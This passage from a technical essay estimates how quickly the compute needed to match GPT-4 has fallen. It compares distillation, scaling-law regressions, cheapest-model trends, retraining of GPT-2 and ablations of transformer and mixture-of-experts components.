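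The connection can be even less direct. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer who uses a GPT model to create training examples for a small program that converts PDF files to clean text. The program then processes a large collection of documents, and a new model trains on the output. It is unclear whether this new model counts as distilled from GPT, because its training text may contain no ideas from GPT, though some of that text would have been unusable without it. Alibaba similarly used an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL, to add text to Qwen3's training data, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. A sensible rule for the strict version would count any model that wrote, rewrote, selected or extracted training text, because judging how much each one contributed would be impractical.

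### Catch-up with and without teachers

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) calls it "unprincipled" to leave distilled models out of estimates of catch-up progress, because developers who are catching up will use whatever larger models they can get. The exception is when a larger model's owner refuses access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' use of Claude.

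One commenter on Scher's post found distillation reassuring, because if a cheap model can match an expensive one only by learning from it, someone must first pay to train the expensive one. That would delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability, but it wouldn't slow the ability's spread for long once other developers could download the expensive model or buy its answers.

Distillation doesn't raise the best capability that the largest training budget can reach. DeepSeek came to a similar view after its own experiment, calling distillation economical and effective but saying that further advances might still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Leading models may still be partly distilled, though. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI distilled its reasoning model o3 partly from the larger GPT-4.5, in which case o3's own compute would understate the total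 compute needed to produce it.

### A run that would meet the strict version

An attempt without help from larger models would start with text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. There is plenty of it. GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, mostly from before September 2021, though OpenAI may have used some of them more than once. People, or models within the compute limit, would have to do all the selecting and cleaning, so the developer couldn't start from FineWeb-Edu.

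Next, the developer would train a helper on this text, use human-written examples to teach it to follow instructions, and have it rewrite part of the collection. In the strict version, the helper has its own budget of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, but a single budget of that size could cover the whole project. Training a helper with 1.5 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. Using it to read 5 trillion tokens and write another 5 trillion takes 3.0 × 10²² more. That leaves about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the final model, enough to train 3 billion active parameters on about 14 trillion tokens if post-training takes only a small share.

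In post-training, the final model would learn to reason without a teacher model, by attempting mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with automatic tests. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without worked examples. R1-Zero learned to check its own work, although its answers were harder to read and sometimes mixed languages. For ordinary conversation, the developer could use human ratings, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

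Such a model would probably beat GPT-4 at competition mathematics and programming, where GPT-4 scores low. DeepSeek's experiment suggests that a model without a teacher keeps most of the gains from reasoning. The biggest doubt is whether a base model this small, with no help from larger ones in pre-training, would be good enough for reinforcement learning to work well. It is much less certain that the model would beat GPT-4 on a broad set of tests. The models that come close to GPT-4 on MMLU had help that this one would lack, and its factual recall would be poor in any case.

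None of the small models that rival GPT-4 is known to meet these conditions. Microsoft used GPT-4o to help train Phi-4, Alibaba used larger Qwen models to help train its small ones, and OpenAI hasn't published what went into gpt-oss-20b. A qualifying run may exist among the fully open projects, such as OLMo 3, whose training text anyone can download and trace. Its training history would have to meet the conditions, and it would have to score above GPT-4.

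## Measuring how fast the compute needed has fallen

The near-tie between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4 on MMLU implied that the compute needed fell about 5.7-fold a year, but that estimate uses only one pair of models and one nearly saturated test. Studies that use more models, or follow one target for longer, give central estimates from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. A 67-fold saving would take about nine years at the lowest of those rates and about one year at the highest.

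### Fitting an equation to many models

The most widely cited rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with the size, training data, publication date and loss of each on standard collections of text. They started from the scaling law in the Chinchilla study,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

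where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the error from having a finite model, and the third is the error from having finite data. Ho and colleagues then let both errors shrink with the publication year Y:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b measure how fast better methods reduce each error. A newer model therefore has a lower loss than an older one with the same N and D, as if it were larger and had trained on more text. With N and D fixed, effective size doubles every (α/a) × ln 2 years and effective data every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to size times data, so the two growth rates add. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would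 double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months for effective compute, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore fell by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or about 2.7, each year, which people usually round to 3. The conference version of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* gives a wider 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly reductions of 64-fold to 1.5-fold.

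Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the equation, and their preferred one explained about 91 percent of the variation in results not used to fit it. It may still be a poor guide to progress since GPT-4. The data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they exclude reasoning models. They also include the switch to the transformer, which GPT-3 and GPT-4 both use. The equation assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute whatever the size of the training run.

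*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers newer models and uses test scores instead of loss. Its statistical method, which also underlies the ECI, assumes that

score = σ(s × (C − d)),

where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, s sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks puts all the models on one scale. The researchers then relate capability to training compute F:

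C = k × log F + q,

where q is the quality of the developer's methods. Models in one family have roughly the same q, so comparing the small and large members gives k. Once k is known, q follows for every other model, and its rise over time is the rate of progress.

The main estimate was 6-fold a year, with intervals from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on the model family. A plain regression on the same kind of data gave 20-fold. The weak point is k, which came from only 12 of Meta's Llama models, as Scher notes in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

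Two models from earlier show how much k matters. Phi-4 scores 17.8 points more than Llama 2-70B on the ECI with nearly the same compute. If tenfold more compute adds 9.3 points, as in the Llama 3.1 family, Phi-4's methods were about 80 times as efficient as Llama 2-70B's. If it adds only 4.3 points, as in the Gemma 2 family, they were about 14,000 times as efficient. Phi-4 is an extreme case because it learned from GPT-4o, but the efficiency estimate for every model in the fit depends on k.

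### When better methods go with less compute

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raised a more basic objection to Ho and colleagues' equation, which assumes that all developers have the same methods at the same date. Some developers have better methods than others, and they choose how much compute to use after finding out how good their methods are. A company that can already lead the market with a modest run has no reason to pay for a huge one. In that case, better methods go with less compute, and the fit underestimates how much compute improves performance.

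An invented dataset shows the effect. Suppose that multiplying effective compute by ten always adds 10 points to a score, and that everyone's methods become ten times as efficient between 2022 and 2024, or 3.2 times as efficient each year. One laboratory always has methods 3.2 times as efficient as its rival's and uses a tenth as much compute as its rival.

| Year | Laboratory | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency of methods | Effective compute | Score |
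|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Frugal | 10²² | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10²² | 55 |
| 2022 | Big | 10²³ | 1 | 10²³ | 60 |
| 2024 | Frugal | 10²³ | 32 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 75 |
| 2024 | Big | 10²⁴ | 10 | 10²⁵ | 80 |

A researcher has only the year, the training compute and the score. Within each year, the laboratory with ten times the compute scores 5 points higher, so the regression gives 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. Between 2022 and 2024, each laboratory increased its compute tenfold and gained 20 points. The researcher would therefore attribute 5 of those points to compute and 15 to better methods. At 5 points per tenfold increase, 15 points equal a 1,000-fold saving in compute, or 32-fold a year, which is ten times the true annual rate. The researcher could not detect the error from the data, because the equation fits all four models perfectly.

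The bias can also go the other way. If the big laboratory had the better methods, the estimated gain from tenfold more compute would be 15 points, and progress would appear to be only 1.5-fold a year. Whitfill thinks either direction is possible, since the companies with the most data may also have the best engineers. In simulations based on the dates and dataset sizes in Ho and colleagues' study, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 93 percent when better methods were used with less data, and at 16.5 percent when they were used with more.

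Whitfill found a hint that the published rate is too high. Controlled experiments, in which the methods stay fixed, give an exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is b divided by β, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the sizes of the models in their data.

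If the whole correction applied to compute, the 2.7-fold rate would shrink to about 12 percent a year, and a 67-fold saving would take 38 years. That is very hard to reconcile with gpt-oss-20b, even if larger models helped train it. The objection gives good reason to distrust the precision of these fits, but little reason to believe that progress is that slow. Whitfill's own estimate with two co-authors, which Epoch AI lists alongside the others, is 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

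One remedy is to give each developer its own term in the regression. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They found that Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. With those differences removed, the compute needed for a given score fell 7.5-fold between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, since the midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart. The correction is incomplete, because models from the same developer also differed in efficiency, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

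*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. It used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score that developers could typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones. Only mathematical reasoning improved steadily. Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold gain is an average, so part of it could come from ordinary developers adopting methods that the best developers already had.

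### Following the cheapest model

Scher used a simpler method that needs no scaling law. For each level of the Artificial Analysis index, Scher found the first model to reach it and then every later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one. A line through those models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. The table shows six of the 12 levels for which this method gave a rate.

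| Index score of at least | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1-fold |

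The median of all the levels is 16-fold a year. Averaging the slopes, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gives 57-fold, which is where the "60×" in the title comes from. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

The row for a score of 20 is the most relevant because the first model on its line is GPT-4, which scored 21.5. It also covers the longest period and has the most models. With the compute needed falling 8.6-fold a year, developers would have closed a 67-fold gap in just under two years, by about February 2025. The lines for 5, 10 and 15 also start with GPT-4, but only because the dataset lacks earlier, weaker models. They therefore start with far more compute than those scores required, which makes the fall look too steep.

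The 30,000-fold figure is so large because of when two models happened to be released. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to score 45, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less estimated compute. Training methods didn't improve that much in a week. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the improvement would be 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year.

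A critic argued that Scher's results depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The critic said both developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, so the rate of catching up with them should be measured separately from the rate of catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Scher had already tested for outliers by removing one model at a time, finding again the models that needed the least compute, and refitting the line. Leaving out both disputed models lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim but pointed out that the average had still moved a lot, almost certainly because of Grok 3 alone. The average's sensitivity to outliers is a good reason to prefer the median.

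The critic also raised leaked questions, practice on the tests and the compute used by long reasoning, and this dataset can't correct for any of them. Picking the model with the lowest estimated compute adds another bias, because it favors models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis found that the compute needed fell about 200-fold a year, because a few entries in Epoch AI's database were wrong.

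Mertens and colleagues show that the measured fall in compute depends greatly on which models are included. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold between January 2023 and, at the latest, March 2025. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. That is at least 6-fold a year for major developers and at least 60-fold a year with small developers included, compared with about 3.5-fold a year from the progress that all developers shared.

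Scher also compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on the tests, which implies that the compute needed fell at least 40-fold a year. Long reasoning explains some of the lead, but even the two base models scored about the same. Alibaba's larger models may have helped with the training data, and seven months is a short time for estimating a yearly rate. Even so, Scher and the critic agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

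### Training an old model again

Researchers can avoid most of these statistical problems by choosing an old model and measuring how little compute it takes to match it today. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI did this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They found that newer methods needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Epoch AI warns that the result depends heavily on the target. Progress looks slow when an old method can reach the target with a little more compute, but enormous when the target is so hard that the old method may never reach it. The choice of target alone could change the measured pace by about a factor of ten.

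Nanochat, Karpathy's small chatbot program, provides a language-model version of this test, and Willison (2026) quotes his figures. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat could train a model that beat GPT-2's average on 22 tests in three hours on eight H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

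Much of the saving comes from better hardware and from using it more fully. Karpathy says that GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens, so its compute was

6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The nanochat run takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The saving can be split into three parts using these totals and the chips' prices and peak speeds.

| Source of the saving | GPT-2, 2019 | Nanochat, 2026 | Factor |
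|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per dollar of hourly rent | 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6.3 |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 11% | 46% | 4.2 |
| Operations needed | 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 22 |

Only the last factor counts towards the 67-fold gap, and spread over seven years it is 1.6-fold a year. The number of training tokens is uncertain because OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. Epoch AI's database assumes 20 passes, twice as many as Karpathy's figure implies, which would raise the saving in operations to 48-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that 6-fold of the saving came from hardware, 2.5-fold from fitting the program to the hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. The last two multiply to 40-fold, which gives almost the same yearly rate.

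Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studies a related competition, in which programmers try to train a model of a fixed size to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Everyone uses the same data, and the organisers record every winning entry, so progress is unusually well documented. Since 2024, nearly all the time saved has come from needing fewer operations, and other improvements have added only a factor of about 1.1. Gundlach estimates a total saving of about 30-fold since GPT-2, or 1.6-fold a year. Including better data and better use of it raises the estimate to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year, but that figure relies partly on a single test, HellaSwag, which may resemble the newer training text.

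These are the cleanest measurements, because the target stays fixed and researchers can count the operations directly. But training GPT-2 took less than 1/300 of GPT-3's compute, and methods that help small models may not help large ones, or the reverse. Gundlach also suspects that some winning entries only work at the competition's scale. The test also leaves out much of what has improved since 2023, such as reasoning through competition mathematics, which nobody would try to teach a model of GPT-2's size.

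For GPT-3 itself, there is an estimate but no training run. An online analysis from January 2024 multiplied the likely savings from better model designs, better data and a better balance between model size and amount of training text, and concluded that OpenAI could reach GPT-3's level with 170 times fewer FLOP. Over four years, that is 3.6-fold a year. The analysis excluded help from models as good as GPT-3 or better, so it fits the strict version of the question fairly well. But the total includes a guess that OpenAI's unpublished methods saved another 3.5-fold, and without it the saving falls to about 49-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. The 170-fold saving also can't be compared directly with the 67-fold gap, because GPT-4 already used several of the improvements.

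### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Matching GPT-2, same data, 2019 to 2026 | 1.6-fold | – |
| Gundlach | Matching GPT-2, better data included | 2.2-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022 to 2025 | about 3.5-fold | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
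| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold (median) | – |

Studies that count more kinds of improvement find higher rates. The lowest rate excludes better data, and the highest includes distillation and long reasoning. For the loss version of the question, about 3-fold a year is the natural starting point. The permissive version allows everything that Scher's data include, so a rate between 6-fold and 16-fold a year is more suitable. The strict version needs a rate for progress in test scores without any help from larger models, which no study measures. That rate is probably between those for the other two versions.

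Little of the work published since February 2026 contains a new measurement, though Gundlach's study does. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work up to September 2026, has no estimate of the overall rate newer than the one in Epoch's February essay. In that essay, Anson Ho guessed 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. Ho found even that figure a little suspicious, since it implies a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (August 2026) repeats the full range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

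*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) combines the 8.4-month doubling time with a rate of 3.2-fold a year based on what users pay to run models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gave an earlier version of the second figure, by tracking the price of reaching a given benchmark score with openly available models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The October paper treats the two rates as agreeing, but Byrnes had already warned against reading much into such a match, because distillation may explain most of the fall in running costs.

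### How long a 67-fold saving takes

If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, a 67-fold saving takes ln 67 ÷ ln r years. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023, and the years can be counted from either date.

| Fall in compute per year | Years needed | Counting from August 2022 | Counting from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 8.9 | July 2031 | February 2032 |
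| 2.1-fold | 5.7 | April 2028 | November 2028 |
| 3-fold | 3.8 | June 2026 | January 2027 |
| 6-fold | 2.3 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | June 2024 | January 2025 |
| 20-fold | 1.4 | January 2024 | August 2024 |

If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, whether developers have already closed the gap as of December 2026 depends on the start date. Ho and colleagues measured the rate using publication dates and Scher used release dates, so their rates predict when a matching model should come out, and GPT-4's release in March 2023 is the consistent starting point. August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, makes more sense for judging when a laboratory could first have trained such a model. Even that may be slightly late, because OpenAI had to settle most of its methods before the training run, which reportedly lasted 90 to 100 days.

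The size of the gap matters about as much. If GPT-4 used twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, closing the gap takes seven and a half months longer at 3-fold a year, or three and a half months longer at 10-fold.

Released models fit the faster rates. If the compute needed fell 6-fold a year from GPT-4's release, a model matching GPT-4 on GPT-3's compute should have appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b that August. At 10-fold a year, it should have appeared in January 2025. Phi-4 came out a month earlier, and its methods would probably have matched GPT-4 with a third of the compute Phi-4 used. Scher's data include some of these models, so they aren't independent confirmation, but they suggest that 3-fold a year is too slow for the permissive version.

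### Two forecasts for September 2026

To test their views, Scher and the critic each predicted the least training compute any model would use to reach a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80 percent interval (FLOP) | Implied fall in a year |
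|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| The critic | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold |

The two forecasts were surprisingly close, given the long argument about methods. The critic added that the index would probably overstate the kind of progress that matters. Both central forecasts are below GPT-3's compute, so if they were right, developers could by now match a model far better than GPT-4 with a GPT-3-sized training run.

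Artificial Analysis has since changed the index so much that nobody can settle the forecasts as written. In January 2026 it dropped three tests, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, as VentureBeat reported. The best score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. After further revisions, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version in August on which the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, so no model of any size had yet reached 65. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, uses nine tests, most of them long agentic tasks or hard science problems.

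A fair check would compare DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with newer models that took less compute to train, on one fixed set of tests. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B has few parameters, and Willison noted in August that it was one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. But if all 27 billion of its parameters are active and Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the Qwen3 models, its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's.

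Qwen 3.5 Flash is a better candidate. By the earlier estimate, its pre-training took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above both central forecasts but inside both intervals. If the model matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the compute needed for that performance fell about 6-fold in under five months.

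## Adding up improvements in model design and training methods

The yearly rates don't separate better model designs from better training text, help from larger models or long reasoning. Researchers have also tested many designs and training methods one at a time, and multiplying their results gives a second, much lower estimate of how far the 67-fold gap has closed. At GPT-3's compute, newer designs and optimizers are about six times as efficient as what OpenAI probably used for GPT-4, with a plausible range from almost no gain to 15 times.

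### Splitting compute between parameters and text

GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it trained on. The Chinchilla study's scaling law, with its fitted constants filled in, shows the cost of that mistake:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters (N) and 300 billion tokens (D), the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002. The last term, which comes from training on too little text, makes up four-fifths of the loss above the floor of 1.69.

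For a fixed compute C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when

N ≈ 1.34 × (C/6)^0.452,

with the rest of the compute going to tokens. At GPT-3's compute that means 24.5 billion parameters and 2.14 trillion tokens, for a loss of 1.954. A developer who only wanted to match GPT-3's loss of 2.002 could train 15 billion parameters on 1.18 trillion tokens, which takes

6 × (1.5 × 10¹⁰) × (1.18 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP,

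or a third of what OpenAI used. (Chinchilla itself had only about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio the saving is 2.6-fold.)

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.002 |
| Cheapest match for GPT-3 | 1.06 × 10²³ | 15 billion | 1.18 trillion | 2.002 |
| Best split of GPT-3's compute | 3.15 × 10²³ | 24.5 billion | 2.14 trillion | 1.954 |
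| GPT-4, from the leaked figures | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 277 billion active | 13 trillion | 1.830 |

According to the formula, when the split is right, multiplying compute by k multiplies the loss above the floor by k^−0.154. Doubling the compute removes 10 percent of that excess loss, and 67 times the compute removes almost half, taking it from 0.264 to 0.138. A new method therefore has to lower the loss by about 0.126 at GPT-3's compute to match the effect of 67 times more compute. The formula describes ordinary transformers trained on DeepMind's text, so GPT-4's real loss was surely different, but the comparison depends only on the ratio.

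The threefold saving from a better split between parameters and tokens doesn't count towards the 67. By the leaked figures, GPT-4's split was already so close to the best one that correcting it would save only about 8 percent of the compute. GPT-4 also reportedly used mixture-of-experts, so that saving wouldn't count either. The better split counts only if the starting point is GPT-3's actual recipe, and the total gain needed is then about 200-fold (3 × 67) rather than 67-fold.

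### Testing one component at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to trace the gains to particular methods. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 8.4-month doubling time. They began with ablations. In each one, they replaced one component of a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

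| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Encoding with fixed waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

Each of these gains is less than a factor of 2, and together they save less than the table suggests. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with four of its components changed back, but the measured gain was 1.33. That measurement is rough, since reading it from individual training curves instead of fitted lines gives 2.7. The researchers compare testing old components in a modern model to putting a Model T engine into a modern car.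 The engine would run worse than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The same thing happened when Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, tokenizers and better data, they could explain only a 76-fold gain at this scale.

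### Gains that grow with the training run

To find the rest, the researchers trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the size of the training steps for each design. The loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Because these exponents differ, the transformer's compute saving over the LSTM grows with scale, multiplying by about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The transformer with older components had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the smaller improvements that separate the two transformers save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

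The saving from Chinchilla's correction also depends on scale. OpenAI's earlier rule, from a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, put too much of any extra compute into parameters, so following it wastes more compute in larger runs. For GPT-3's compute, the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion tokens, and the formula in the paper's appendix implies that correcting it would reduce the compute needed 11-fold. The saving on GPT-3 itself is only threefold because OpenAI didn't follow the rule that far.

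Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including 2 for mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

Gains multiply, so the researchers compare their logarithms. The gains from the two scale-dependent changes multiply to 1,309, and ln 1,309 is 88 percent of ln 3,360. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same improvements would reduce the compute needed only about 20-fold.

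An earlier version of the paper gave a much higher total. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, still quotes that total as 21,400-fold, almost exactly the gain the researchers set out to explain. The total in the latest version falls short of that gain by a factor of 6.5. The researchers say the gap could come from data, tokenizers, many smaller improvements or errors in the exponents.

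The exponents are the weakest part of the estimate. The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule for estimating training compute, so the extrapolation spans a more than 60,000-fold increase in compute. When the researchers widened or narrowed the gap between the exponents by 25 percent, holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total.

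This matters for the GPT-4 comparison because a saving measured against an old design can keep rising after the methods have stopped improving. The paper's example is a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all trained in the same way. They appear to gain 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers. GPT-4 was already a transformer with a good split and mixture-of-experts, so only a factor of about 1.3 remains of the 3,360. Even that is generous, because OpenAI could have used any of those components in 2022. The study stops in mid-2023, so it can't rule out larger gains since then.

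### A second test at two sizes

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also separates improvements that need scale from those that don't. Using published results, it estimates gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts, and about 1.7 times each for rotary encoding and layer normalization (one way of rescaling the signal). The 11 comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Those models differ in many other ways, so 7 is the better estimate.

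They then trained copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, adding one method at a time.

| Method | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention computes attention while moving less data to and from the chip's memory. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes without changing the number of operations. The last two methods reduce the resources attention needs, either by having parts of the model share stored information or by limiting each token's attention to some of the earlier ones. They harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one, as the researchers expected of methods that need scale.

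But the methods that were supposed to work equally well at any scale lost much of their benefit when the model doubled in size, so the 3.48 may not hold for a run with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The figures for sparse attention are also hard to trust. In the larger model, it finished with a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), which should give a gain above 1 by the study's own definition. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by one of the researchers, acknowledges that the models were small and that the team didn't test mixture-of-experts. GPT-3 already had layer normalization, and the other methods date from before GPT-4 finished training, so none of them can be assumed to be new since GPT-4.

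### Smaller and more numerous experts

Mixture-of-experts is the improvement that has had the most room to grow since GPT-4. GPT-4 reportedly had 16 large experts and sent each token through two. Newer models divide the same capacity into hundreds of small experts and use a smaller share of them for each token. This lets a model hold more parameters for the same compute and choose a more suitable combination of experts for each token.

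Estimates of how much compute a mixture-of-experts model saves over an ordinary "dense" transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, range from 2-fold to more than 20-fold. Gundlach's team took the 2-fold figure from older comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) predicts savings of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40-fold at 10²⁵, using curves fitted to more than 100 models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. The fit puts the lowest achievable loss at 0.47, while most other studies of web text put it between 1.7 and 2.0, so the prediction for very large runs deserves caution.

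For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models and predicted that a sparse model would save just over 7-fold in compute at 10²² FLOP. They tested this in a larger run by training a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters (17.5 billion in total) and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The sparse model averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model, but did much worse on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 35.7 compared with 48.0.

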